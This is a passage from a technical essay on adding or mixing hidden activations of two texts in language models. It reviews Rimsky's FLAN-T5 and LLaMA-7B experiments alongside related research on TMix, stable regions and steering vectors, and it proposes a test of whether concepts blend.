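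The products q(aᵢ)·k(aⱼ) and q(bᵢ)·k(bⱼ) are the scores from two separate runs. The other two products compare words across the texts and would occur in neither run. Each position also gets only one set of attention weights for both texts. If "delicious" attends strongly to "cake", then "injuring", which shares a position with "delicious", has to attend just as strongly to "while", which shares a position with "cake". Adding after block 12 avoids both problems within the encoder, because each text has already gone through every attention step on its own.

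On the other hand, the later blocks are the only part of the encoder that could turn a sum into a single, joint situation. If the activations are added after block 12, only the decoder can do this. Perhaps the best place to add is between the early and late blocks, where the encoder has mostly processed each text but some blocks remain. Rimsky's main example, at 9/12, is in that range, but one example is not evidence that the range is best. At 1x, the sum's extra length also weakens the effect of the remaining blocks.

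One could measure after which encoder block the decoder can identify what a sentence is about. *DecoderLens* (Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2023) did this for other encoder-decoder models by giving the decoder the vectors from an intermediate encoder layer instead of the final one. In models for question answering, logical reasoning, speech recognition and translation, the simpler subtasks were already solved with high precision at low and intermediate layers. For Rimsky's model, one could run only the broken-leg input and have the decoder answer from each block in turn. If answers about pain appeared only from block 6 onward, for example, adding at block 1 would mean adding words, while adding at block 9 would mean adding something more like situations.

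### TMix, an earlier version of the same operation

Three years before Rimsky's post, Chen, Yang and Yang (2020), in *MixText*, mixed the hidden vectors of two texts partway through an encoder and measured the effect at different depths. Their method, TMix, trains text classifiers when labelled examples are scarce. It adapts mixup, which trains image classifiers on overlaid pairs of pictures. Words can't be overlaid like pixels, so TMix mixes hidden vectors instead. Chen and colleagues cited earlier work in which decoding from a point between two hidden vectors produced a sentence that mixed both meanings.

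Their encoder was BERT-base, a widely used model with 12 layers and no decoder. TMix runs two texts separately up to layer m, takes a weighted average, and passes the result through the remaining layers:

h̃ₘ = λ · hₘ(text 1) + (1 − λ) · hₘ(text 2)

h̃ₗ = Layerₗ(h̃ₗ₋₁) for every later layer l

A small classifier then reads the average of the final vectors and assigns a probability to each label. TMix mixes the correct labels in the same proportion:

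ỹ = λ · y(text 1) + (1 − λ) · y(text 2)

If text 1 is a sports story, text 2 is a business story and λ is 0.6, training pushes the classifier toward predicting 60% sports and 40% business. For each batch, Chen and colleagues drew λ at random and replaced it with 1 − λ if it was below 0.5, so text 1 always had at least half the weight. With fewer than 100 labelled examples per class, they chose the distribution so that λ was usually close to 0.5. An even mixture in TMix has the same proportions as Rimsky's 1x, without the extra vector length.

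They also drew the layer at random for each batch from a fixed set, which they chose using earlier research on what BERT's layers represent. For instance, layer 3 best captured surface properties such as sentence length, while layer 9 could help detect swapped clauses. Chen and colleagues settled on layers 7, 9 and 12, which contain both syntactic and semantic information. They compared this set with others on sorting AG News stories into four topics, after training on only ten labelled stories per topic.

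| Layers at which TMix mixed | Accuracy on AG News | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| none | 69.5% | baseline |
| 0, 1, 2 | 69.3% | −0.2 |
| 3, 4 | 70.4% | +0.9 |
| 6, 7, 9 | 71.9% | +2.4 |
| 7, 9, 12 | 74.1% | +4.6 |
| 6, 7, 9, 12 | 72.2% | +2.7 |
| 3, 4, 6, 7, 9, 12 | 71.6% | +2.1 |

Mixing at the lowest layers had no effect, but mixing at layers 7, 9 and 12 (counting the embedding layer as layer 0) raised accuracy by 4.6 points. This measured result resembles Rimsky's impression. Adding layer 6 to the best set lowered accuracy by 1.9 points, a large drop given that training would have used that layer only a quarter of the time. Chen and colleagues explain that layer 6 mainly captures the depth of the syntax tree, which is of little use for finding a topic. With 40 training stories and no margins of error in the table, some of these differences could also be due to chance.

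### Why TMix's gains are not evidence of blending

TMix uses mixtures only during training. The test stories are unmixed, so the accuracy measures how well the trained model handles single inputs. Even if the 4.6-point difference is entirely real, it doesn't show that a sum of hidden vectors represents two ideas.

Training on mixtures also changes the model. Chen and colleagues describe mixup as a constraint that makes a model behave linearly between its training examples. A classifier trained to give 60% and 40% for a mixture might not have done so beforehand. Rimsky's decoder was never trained on mixtures, so its output for a sum of activations has to come from the way FLAN-T5 already represents text. That makes her experiment the better test of linearity, even though her results are far less systematic.

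The classifier's output also does not distinguish a blend of two topics from two separate texts. "60% sports, 40% business" is correct both for a story about the price of football clubs and for a sports story placed beside an unrelated business story.

The gains may not depend on mixing hidden vectors. *SSMix* (Yoon, Kim and Park, 2021) compared TMix with methods that swap words between two texts before the model reads them. The crudest of these methods replaces randomly chosen words in one text with the words at the same positions in the other, and mixes the labels accordingly. The resulting sentence is usually nonsense. On TREC-fine, a set of questions sorted into 47 types, this method raised BERT's accuracy from 86.68% to 89.20%, while TMix raised it to 90.16%. Word swapping therefore achieved most of TMix's gain without adding any hidden vectors. Both methods probably work largely by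 making it harder for the model to memorize its few training examples.

### Weaker gains in later tests

Later papers mostly found smaller gains than *MixText* did. Besides Yoon and colleagues, three groups tested TMix or a similar method. *MixUp Training Leads to Reduced Overfitting and Improved Calibration* (Zhang and Vaidya, 2021) mixed at a random layer of BERT and, for comparison, at the input and the final sentence vector. *DOUBLEMIX* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2022) and *MSMIX* (Ye, Wang and Chen, 2023) compared their own methods with TMix.

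| Test | Training examples | Accuracy without mixing | Accuracy with hidden-layer mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MixText*, AG News | 40 | 69.5% | 74.1% |
| *MixText*, AG News | 10,000 | 90.8% | 91.0% |
| Zhang and Vaidya, AG News | 32 | 81.9% | 82.3% |
| Zhang and Vaidya, film reviews | 32 | 68.2% | 72.3% |
| *DOUBLEMIX*, whether one sentence follows from another | 1,000 | 69.8% | 71.0% |
| *DOUBLEMIX*, sentiment | full dataset | 91.1% | 91.1% |
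| Yoon and colleagues, paraphrases | 364,000 | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Yoon and colleagues, question types | 5,500 | 86.7% | 90.2% |
| Ye and colleagues, customer intents in Chinese | 28,509 | 91.8% | 92.6% |

The gains are largest where data are scarce or there are many labels, and close to zero elsewhere. Yoon and colleagues' procedure was unlikely to show a loss, because they first trained without mixing, then continued with mixing, and reported the best result from either phase. The small gains are consistent with evidence cited in *A Survey on Data Augmentation for Text Classification* (Bayer, Kaufhold and Reuter, 2021) that many ways of creating artificial training texts don't improve large pretrained models, which are already insensitive to the kinds of changes involved.

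The two AG News results from small training sets are hard to reconcile. Zhang and Vaidya's unmixed model reached 81.9% after training on 32 stories, while the one in *MixText* reached only 69.5% after 40, although both started from the same version of BERT. The gap is almost three times TMix's best gain. Differences in the training stories, test stories or training settings must explain this gap, and any of these could also have affected the comparison between layers.

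Later papers don't support a clear advantage for late layers either. Yoon and colleagues also mixed the texts' embeddings, before any layer had processed them, and this did about as well as TMix at layers 7, 9 and 12, scoring 90.04% on the question types against TMix's 90.16%. *DOUBLEMIX* compares layer sets for a method that mixes a text with slightly altered versions of itself. Layers 0, 1 and 2 gained 1.18 points, layers 3 and 4 gained 1.79, and layers 7, 9 and 12 gained 1.53. The best set, layers 9, 10 and 12, gained 2.05, so all the sets helped and the differences were small. Ye and colleagues found that always mixing at the last layer usually did worse than choosing an earlier one at random. Their method swaps coordinates between two texts' vectors instead of averaging them as TMix does, but the result is still the opposite of what Rimsky's impression would suggest.

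Zhang and Vaidya's results on grammar are more useful for her experiment. On CoLA, where the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical, mixing at hidden layers lowered the score from 52.5 to 51.0, and mixing the input embeddings lowered it to 50.8 (100 is perfect and 0 is chance). Mixing the final sentence vectors, one per text, did not lower the score. Zhang and Vaidya explain that matching texts word by word can disrupt the syntax, for example by averaging a noun with a verb. The differences are only about two standard errors, but the explanation applies directly to "banana" plus "yourself".

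They also compared ways of handling texts of different lengths, which Rimsky's write-up doesn't specify. On a sentiment task with 64 training examples, padding the shorter text of each pair with separator tokens to match the longer one, before mixing at the input, gave 82.0% accuracy. Padding every text to the length of the longest in the dataset gave 69.2%. Anyone replicating Rimsky's experiment should probably pad as little as possible.

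### Adding in FLAN-T5's decoder

In her replies to readers, Rimsky reported that adding activations in FLAN-T5's decoder "worked much more poorly" than in the encoder and often led to grammatical errors.

Rimsky attributed this to the different roles of the encoder and decoder. Mixing in the encoder lets the model integrate the added activations early, but she suggested that starting in the decoder may give the decoder a confusing representation of the data. She suspected that the method would work better in decoder-only models because they don't rely on a separate encoder for the input.

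Her explanation seems right, but the architecture suggests a more specific one. Each decoder position has to produce the next word of the answer. In her main example, the unmodified poetry answer begins "The person would" and the unmodified broken-leg answer begins "A combination of". Adding the broken-leg run's vector at the position that produces the third word pushes the decoder toward "The person of", and a similar clash can occur at nearly every word.

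Adding activations in the decoder also creates a conflict between its two sources of information. The residual stream then contains something about the leg, while cross-attention still supplies only information about the poetry competition. Adding them in the encoder avoids this conflict, because cross-attention reads the same mixed vectors at every step.

Rimsky doesn't describe how she matched the two decoder runs, so it's unclear how much of the trouble was avoidable. One could test this by giving both runs the same partial answer at each step, so that both continue the same words. If the grammar recovers, mismatched words were the main problem; otherwise, the conflict with cross-attention is a likelier cause.

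### Attention values in LLaMA-7B

Soon afterwards, Rimsky tried a decoder-only model, LLaMA-7B, which has 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. In *Activation adding experiments with llama-7b*, she added attention values instead of whole block outputs, at Dmitry Vaintrob's suggestion. These values are the vectors that an attention step averages once it has computed its weights. If Aᵢⱼ is the weight that position i gives to position j in the base run, and c is the multiplier, position i receives

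Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · (vⱼ(base) + c · vⱼ(mix))

When only the attention values are added, the base input alone determines the attention weights at that layer. This avoids, at least until the next layer, the scores between one text's queries and the other's keys that arise when whole vectors are added before an attention step. Rimsky compared the two versions and found that adding attention values gave better, more intelligible results in almost all cases.

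Her multipliers look large, but they aren't comparable to those in FLAN-T5. They scale the values, which feed a single update to a residual stream that has already collected around 40 updates by layer 20. Multiplying one such update by ten changes the stream much less than multiplying the whole stream by ten.

She first reported a test close to the poetry and broken-leg example. The base input was "People who break their legs generally feel", and the mixing input was the same sentence about people who win the lottery. With values added at layer 12, the model continued with "better after a few days". With values from a different token, it continued with "better when they are walking on crutches". Both continuations are more cheerful than the unmodified one about pain in the lower leg, but they show a change of mood more than a combination of the two situations. Neither mentions luck or money,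 and people do usually feel better a few days after breaking a leg.

The examples in the follow-up post are more distinct. Rimsky used "My favourite food is" as the base input and added values at layer 20 with a multiplier of 10. When the mixing input was about being vegan and liking animals and nature, the model named a veggie burger. When it was about being a carnivore and loving meat, the model named "a good old fashioned burger". Only the mixing input changed, so the difference between the answers must come from it. The post doesn't give the unmodified continuation, so the model might have named a burger anyway.

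In the example about Germany's capital, she added the list of French foods at layer 25, and the model continued with "Paris, but the capital of France is Paris". This fails as a blend, but it is one of the more interesting results because neither input mentions France. Baguettes, cheese and croissants seem to have added something like "French", which changed the fact the model retrieved. A simpler explanation is that the foods made the word "Paris" more likely without any idea of a country in between. Asking for Germany's language or currency with the same addition would help distinguish these explanations, since "French" and "franc" are less obvious words to find near "croissant".

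Rimsky also tried negative multipliers, which subtract the mixing input's values. If activations are sums of concept directions, this should remove a concept or push toward its opposite. With "I am helpful, harmless and honest" as the mixing input and a multiplier of 10, the model continued a sentence about meeting friends with wanting to know how they are doing. At −10, the speaker doesn't ask and isn't interested in "their jobs, their marriages, their children", which is close to an exact reversal. The reversal was less exact with "I am an evil deceptive AI", which made the model's favourite film characters villains at 10 but "a little off" and "quirky" at −10, not really the opposite of evil. Subtracting a whole text also subtracts its grammar, its first person and its subject, so there is no particular reason to expect a clean opposite.

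In LLaMA-7B, as in the encoder, Rimsky found that adding values at later layers was more effective, especially with a high multiplier. At earlier layers, it had almost no effect or made the output nonsensical. However, she judged both models by reading their outputs. For LLaMA-7B, she began by trial and error, then automated the search across attention heads and scaling factors, which also made it more likely that some outputs would look good by chance.

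### From one text to an average over many

At the end of the post, Rimsky wrote that it would be interesting to find reliable ways of generating steering vectors for a specific purpose, such as a persona, helpfulness or honesty. Contrastive activation addition, which Rimsky and colleagues published in 2024 with Turner among the authors, does this. For n pairs of examples, its averaged difference is

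v = (1/n) · Σₖ (h(positive example k) − h(negative example k))

Averaging removes most of what is specific to any one example. If each difference is the behaviour's direction plus a remainder that varies independently from pair to pair, the remainder in the average of 100 pairs is about a tenth as long as in a single pair. Rimsky and colleagues tested the vectors on Llama 2 Chat, partly with multiple-choice questions about behaviour, and used positive or negative coefficients to adjust how strongly the model showed the behaviour.

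The basic technique, taking the difference between two averages, is older than language-model steering. Researchers first used it in 2016 to edit generated images, according to *AxBench* (2025). *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) describes contrasting the average activations of two groups as a common way to build a steering vector, and adds that the same vector can have different effects depending on the hidden state and the computation that follows.

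This was clearly better for controlling a model than adding one text's activations. The FLAN-T5 experiment, however, was about the peculiarities of the mixing input.

### Recent work on encoders and text streams

Little of this later research has studied encoder-decoder language models. The recent work most similar to Rimsky's encoder experiment is in image generation, where a text encoder processes the prompt and another network turns noise into a picture step by step.

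*SHIFT* (2026) builds steering vectors for both the text encoder and the image network from pairs of prompts such as "an elephant" and "an elephant in cyberpunk style". For the text encoder, it takes the difference in the pooled embedding, a single vector that summarizes the whole prompt, so the words of the two prompts don't need to be aligned. For the image network, it takes average differences at the text tokens after chosen blocks, with a separate vector for each token position. Its most general form also uses a separate set of vectors for each denoising step. This is more elaborate than choosing one block to add at, because the right vector may differ by block, position and denoising step.

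Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) instead used the same vectors for every prompt and token in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*. They started from image generators that others had improved through reinforcement learning, for example at rendering requested words legibly. They left the original generator's weights unchanged and added the vectors to the outputs of its blocks, fitting them so that its predictions matched those of the improved version. Across six image models, this recovered 90.0% to 96.3% of the improvement.

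Plain averages did much worse. When Meral and colleagues used the average difference in activations between the original and improved models, they recovered between 12.2% and 79.0%. For rendering words, the part of the fitted vectors at right angles to the averages kept 96% of the fitted vectors' gain. The average change in activations can therefore miss nearly all of what produces the gain, which is a reason for caution about contrast vectors in general.

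They also traced how the vectors affected the picture. In the model they examined, image tokens attend to text tokens, somewhat as FLAN-T5's decoder attends to the encoder's output. When they had the image tokens attend to the text tokens' keys and values from an unsteered run, most of the gain disappeared. The fixed vectors made the generator much better at rendering the words each prompt specified, but they contained nothing about any particular prompt, so the prompt-specific part had to come from the network that processed them afterwards. Rimsky's added vectors do contain the details of a broken leg, but FLAN-T5's remaining blocks and decoder could likewise have produced the step from pain and a prize to "overcoming".

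## Whether outputs change gradually or switch

Rimsky published answers at no more than four scale factors for any pair, too few to show how an answer about a poetry prize turns into one about a broken leg. Other researchers have varied such mixtures in small steps. At each step, the rest of the network receives (1 − w)·a + w·b, where a and b are the two texts' vectors and w is the weight on the second.

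Suppose the rest of the network, F, were linear. Then

F((1 − w)·a + w·b) = (1 − w)·F(a) + w·F(b)

and the output's distance from F(a) would grow in a straight line as w rises from 0 to 1. If the network instead treats every mixture as one text or the other, the output hardly moves at first, then jumps, then hardly moves again.

Whether the outputs change in a straight line or jump is weak evidence about whether concepts combine linearly. The linear representation hypothesis concerns the vector at the point of mixing. That vector may contain triumph and pain, each at half strength, while a later feed-forward step responds only to whichever is stronger. A gradual shift from "proud" to "hurt" may reflect only greater uncertainty about which text the model was given. The content of the intermediate outputs therefore matters more than the shape of the curve.

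### Sentences between two sentences

Researchers decoded text from points between two hidden vectors before transformers existed. In *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* (2015), Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues used recurrent networks to encode a sentence as one vector and generate a sentence from it. They took points along a straight line between two of these vectors and decoded the most probable words at each point.

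A plain autoencoder, which learns only to reproduce its input, did badly. It produced "horses are to buy any groceries" between "i went to the store to buy some groceries" and "horses are my favorite animal". Bowman and colleagues then trained a variational autoencoder, which adds noise to each vector and penalizes vectors that stray from a standard bell-shaped distribution. The decoder must therefore produce plausible sentences from a region around each vector instead of a single point. Its intermediate sentences were grammatical, including "it was dark and cold" and "there was a pause" between "he was silent for a long moment" and "it was my turn".

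These sentences are fluent but don't blend the two endpoints, since neither endpoint mentions darkness or cold. Bowman and colleagues found that the vectors mostly held syntactic information, such as the number of words and their parts of speech. The variational model's test was also easier, because its paths ran between random points in the region that training had covered.

Rimsky's outputs from mixed vectors were fluent even though FLAN-T5's training included no such noise or penalty. The same paper suggests a possible reason, since nearly every training run without countermeasures produced a decoder that ignored the sentence vector and relied on the words it had already written. A capable decoder can write fluently by itself, which is another reason not to treat fluent answers as evidence of a meaningful mixture.

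### Stable regions

In large language models, changing a hidden activation in small steps often reveals a jump in the output. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) tested five decoder-only models from the OLMo and Qwen2 families, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. For each of two prompts, they recorded the vector at the last position after the first layer. In the first prompt's run, they replaced that vector with a mixture of the two, using 50 evenly spaced weights from 0 to 1, and measured how far the last layer's output at that position moved.

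Some of their prompts differed only in the last word. When one prompt ended in "a cloud of mist" and the other in "a cloud of dust", the distance grew almost linearly in the smallest Qwen2 model. When a sentence about a house ended in "was very" or "was in", the output stayed nearly constant, jumped, and stayed nearly constant again. The model's relative scores for the two likely next words, "quiet" and "a", followed much the same curve. Janiak and colleagues call the flat stretches stable regions, sets of activations that produce nearly the same output.

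The next experiment used 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books. The median curve again had a jump, which was sharper in larger models and later in training. Randomly initialized networks gave nearly straight lines, so the jumps are learned and not due to the architecture alone. In Qwen2-1.5B, mixing after layer 7 gave smoother curves than mixing after layer 1, though still with a clear jump near the middle. GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models behaved similarly, but Gemma did not.

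Janiak and colleagues suggest that the regions correspond to differences in meaning, but their examples make this doubtful. They list "call her" and "call him" as a dissimilar pair, but "pages of" and "pages in" as a similar one. The two groups seem to be separated more by the word likely to follow each prompt than by the concepts in it. The groups also differed less in larger Qwen2 models, which Janiak and colleagues think is because more capable models make finer distinctions even between very similar prompts.

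The large test is also limited because it changes only the last position. Even at w = 1, the model has the second prompt's final vector in the first prompt's context. After one layer, that vector probably represents little more than a word. The result is therefore good evidence about switching between words but weaker evidence about switching between situations, such as a prize and an injury. In a workshop version, *Boundaries of stable regions in activation space of LLMs become sharper* (2024), Janiak and colleagues describe the experiments as preliminary.

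### Where the jumps arise

*Activation Plateaus* (2025), a follow-up on GPT-2 Large, traces the flat stretches to the feed-forward steps. Holding those steps' outputs at their average over all the mixtures removed the flat stretches completely, while doing the same with the attention steps made little difference. A version of the model without normalization gave almost the same curves as the original. The jump became sharper as the number of layers between the mixing and the measurement increased.

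If FLAN-T5 works in the same way, the depth of the addition should affect how well concepts mix. An addition after block 1 of the base encoder leaves eleven feed-forward steps that can push the mixture toward one text. An addition after block 11 leaves one, and after block 12 there are none. This would help explain Rimsky's impression that later additions merged concepts better. Her sums also reduce the relative strength of the remaining blocks, which should make any switch less abrupt. However, the decoder has twelve feed-forward steps of its own, which could still push the result toward one text.

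### Pushing toward two concepts at once

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested whether models respond less to mixtures of concepts than to single concepts. They rotated the activations of ordinary text toward a concept direction, such as the average difference between sentences like "He ran home" and "She ran home", and recorded how far they had to rotate before the output changed substantially. They then repeated this for mixtures of two directions.

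Let s₁ and s₂ be the sizes of the push needed along each direction alone, and u₁ and u₂ the amounts along each direction when a mixture reaches the edge of the plateau. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted the exponent p in

(u₁/s₁)ᵖ + (u₂/s₂)ᵖ = 1

If p is 2, the model responds only to the overall size of the push, after adjusting for its sensitivity to each direction. If p is larger, a push toward a mixture of concepts must be larger than a push toward a single concept to have the same effect. For random directions, p was near 2, while for concept directions it had a median of 2.30 and a mean of 2.42. The value for concept directions stayed above 2 in six models from different families, including Gemma-2-9B, so the earlier exception may not extend to every Gemma model or every test.

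They interpret this as error correction. A network that stores more features than it has dimensions constantly produces small, accidental mixtures of features, and it must suppress them while still responding to real features. They also consider other explanations, such as a general robustness learned in training.

The models resist mixtures only slightly, and for Rimsky's question the size of this effect matters more than its cause. If a model is equally sensitive to both concepts, an even mixture has to be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as an equally effective push toward one concept. At p = 2.3, the mixture has to be about 5% larger, compared with 41% if each concept had a completely separate threshold.

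Once the push was large enough, a mixture could produce text that combined both concepts well. When pushed toward both poverty and femininity, Gemma-2-9B continued "The other day I met someone who" by describing a homeless woman who slept on the street. This is only one sample, though, and poverty and gender don't compete the way triumph and pain do.

Plateaus may also explain why most of Rimsky's answers at 0.1x were identical to the base answer, since a scale factor that small barely rotates the activations.

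### Between apples and bananas

Mixing word embeddings seems at first to give the opposite result from the jumps Janiak and colleagues found. In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) replaced a word in a prompt with a weighted average of two words' embeddings. They tested Llama 2 and 3, Gemma 1 and 2, Phi 3 and Mistral, all decoder-only models.

| Mixed words | Prompt | Result between the two words |
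|---|---|---|
| apples, bananas | Are they red? | a smooth change from "yes" to "no" |
| apples, bananas | Are they a fruit? | "yes" throughout |
| apples, bananas | What is their most common colour? | "green" in Llama 3, Gemma 1 and Mistral, and partly in Gemma 2 |
| apples, bananas | Repeat the word | only tokens related to apples and bananas |
| cats, dogs | Are they animals? | yes throughout |
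| cats, dogs | Do they meow? | the answer depends on the weight |

The results for cats and dogs cover only four models, because Llama 2 and Phi 3 split the two sentences into different numbers of tokens. Marro and colleagues also mixed logical operators, such as AND with either OR or NAND. The mixtures behaved like "fuzzy" operators, with truth values between true and false. This result is harder to interpret because the models often got the unmixed operators wrong.

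Marro and colleagues conclude from the colour question that some models represent a fruit between apples and bananas that is neither red nor yellow. A simpler explanation is that apples and unripe bananas can both be green. "Green" may be a fairly likely answer for each word, and become the most likely answer when the input only partly supports "red" and "yellow". The answer "yes" to the fruit question likewise requires only that apples and bananas are both fruits. A probability of 0.5 for "Are they red?" doesn't show that the model represents a half-red fruit either, since the model could be uncertain whether the word is "apples" or "bananas".

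A larger test used 50 pairs of objects and four yes-or-no questions per pair, at 40 steps per question. The questions were about a property of both objects, a property of each one alone, and a property of neither. Both versions of a question had to have the same number of tokens, which left 59.3% of the cases usable across the six models.

For each curve, Marro and colleagues divided the steepest slope by the total range of the output. On a path of length 1, a straight line scores 1, and a jump within a single step scores about 40. The average score was 6.2, with model averages ranging from 5.0 for Llama 3 to 9.3 for Phi 3. The outputs changed continuously, but at their steepest point they changed about six times faster than a straight line would, which looks more like a soft switch than a steady change. The average may exaggerate the steepness, because half the questions have the same expected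 answer for both objects, and dividing by a very small range can make a minor fluctuation look steep.

In 20.8% of the usable cases, the probability of "yes" or "no" went at least 0.05 outside the range set by the two unmixed words. The share was 32.4% in Llama 3 and 9.5% in Gemma 2. This is the paper's most useful result for Rimsky's experiment, because plain averaging of the two answers' probabilities, the most serious rival explanation for Rimsky's blends, can't account for these cases. The result shows that mixed embeddings can have effects of their own, but not that those effects are meaningful.

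### A mixture that later layers remove

In *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that a model can begin with a mix of two words and end with one. They studied soft thinking, in which a model receives a weighted average of the embeddings of likely next words instead of one word's embedding. Its supporters hope this lets the model follow several lines of reasoning in parallel.

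Over nearly a million reasoning steps on competition mathematics, the 32-billion-parameter model QwQ made almost the same predictions after a mixed input as after its most probable word alone. This is not very surprising if that word often had most of the weight. In a more informative second test, Wu and colleagues chose points where two words led to very different continuations, gave them weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and translated each layer's activations into word predictions. Both continuations gained strength over the first two or three layers, and then the one with the larger weight dominated.

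Word choice probably explains much of why Marro and colleagues' results were smoother. Apples and bananas fit into the same sentences and share most of their properties, so a model can process much of the mixture the same way at every weight. Wu and colleagues deliberately chose words that call for different continuations. The studies also differ in which position they changed. Janiak and colleagues changed the last position, which has to produce the next word, whereas Marro and colleagues usually changed a word inside a question, where later positions could still draw on it.

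*From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes activations in a way that fits both findings. It uses many regions, each with a centre and a few directions of its own, instead of one set of directions for the whole space. One region in Llama-3.1-8B covers several film genres, and its local directions separate themes within them. A mixture of two activations from the same region can then change gradually along a meaningful direction, while a mixture of activations from different regions has to cross a boundary. Apples and bananas may share a region, while "very" and "in" may not. It isn't obvious whether a poetry prize and a broken leg share one, since they answer the same question but describe very different events.

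### Many positions and a choice of words

The transformers in these text experiments were all decoder-only, and nearly all the experiments changed a single position. Rimsky changes as many positions as the two texts allow, and the decoder can read them all. Suppose three positions each switch abruptly from representing the competition to representing the injury, at weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. At w = 0.6, two represent the injury and one represents the competition. The decoder could then write about both, and the answer could change gradually as w rises, even though no position ever holds a blend of the two.

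An encoder may also be less likely to switch, because each position only has to provide useful information to the decoder, while the last position of a decoder-only model must lead to one next word. If stable regions mainly reflect the choice of a next word, they may be weaker in an encoder.

Image generators give some evidence about encoders. Matsuhira and colleagues' blended pictures came from averaged text vectors. *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Olearo, Longari and colleagues, 2025) compared interpolation of the text encoder's vectors with three methods that combine prompts during image generation. In a study with 100 participants and 22 pairs of concepts, no method was best in every case, and the results depended on prompt order, the distance between the concepts and the random seed. Mixed encoder vectors can produce mixed pictures, though not reliably. This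 may not carry over to text, because a decoder has to choose one word at a time and can't show two things at once as a picture can.

That choice can make a gradual change look like a jump. In this invented example, "proud" and "hurt" are the only possible next words. The gap between their scores falls in a straight line from 4 to −4, and the decoder always writes the more probable word:

| Weight w | Score gap | Probability of "proud" | Word written |
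|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.98 | proud |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.88 | proud |
| 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.60 | proud |
| 0.55 | −0.4 | 0.40 | hurt |
| 0.75 | −2 | 0.12 | hurt |
| 1 | −4 | 0.02 | hurt |

So the horse fall appearing in the painting answer at 1.5x but not at 1x is not evidence of an abrupt change inside the encoder.

### The missing measurement on FLAN-T5

A suitable test would record the encoder's vectors and the decoder's probabilities at each weight, not only the text. The two inputs in each pair should have the same number of tokens, so that every position has a counterpart without padding. Some pairs should be close in meaning, such as a broken leg and a broken arm, and others very different, such as a prize and an injury.

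For each pair of inputs, the test would mix their activations at all positions after a chosen block, using 51 weights from 0 to 1. Plain averages shorten the vectors at weights near 0.5, and Rimsky's sums lengthen them. Both change how much the remaining blocks contribute. *Activation Plateaus* avoids most of this by rotating from one vector to the other while the length changes evenly. With 100 pairs and all 12 blocks, the test would require 61,200 encoder runs, a small job for a model with 250 million parameters.

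At each position, one can then compare the encoder's final vector x with the vectors A and B from the two unmodified runs, using the relative distance

|x − A| / (|x − A| + |x − B|)

which goes from 0 to 1. Plotting each position separately would reveal whether some switch earlier than others.

The decoder should score fixed answers instead of writing new ones, so that one changed word doesn't affect the rest. Three answers are enough: the base answer, the mixing answer, and the joint answer, which is what the unmodified model writes when the prompt names both events. The joint answer may score fairly well at intermediate mixing strengths just because it shares words with the other two, so its score should be compared with its score under the average of the probabilities from the two unmodified runs.

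| What happens inside the model | Relative distance at each position | Score of the joint answer |
|---|---|---|
| The concepts combine | changes gradually | highest in the middle, and above the score from averaged probabilities |
| The whole encoder switches | jumps at about the same weight everywhere | no clear peak in the middle |
| Positions switch separately | jumps at different weights | may peak in the middle, but not if the decoder can read only one position |

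A gradual curve would not show whether the encoder processes the midpoint like an ordinary text. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), a conceptual paper on intermediate states in language models, lists occupying a stable region as one of several signs that such a state matters in the model's processing. This condition is demanding because, according to *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024), stable regions, or plateaus, surround the activations that real text produces but not random points drawn from the same distribution.

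One could test this by adding a little random noise to the mixed vectors at w = 0.5 and to the vectors of each unmixed text. If the same noise changed the output much more for the mixture than for the unmixed texts, the mixture would lie outside any stable region, even if the decoder turned it into a good sentence about triumph and pain.
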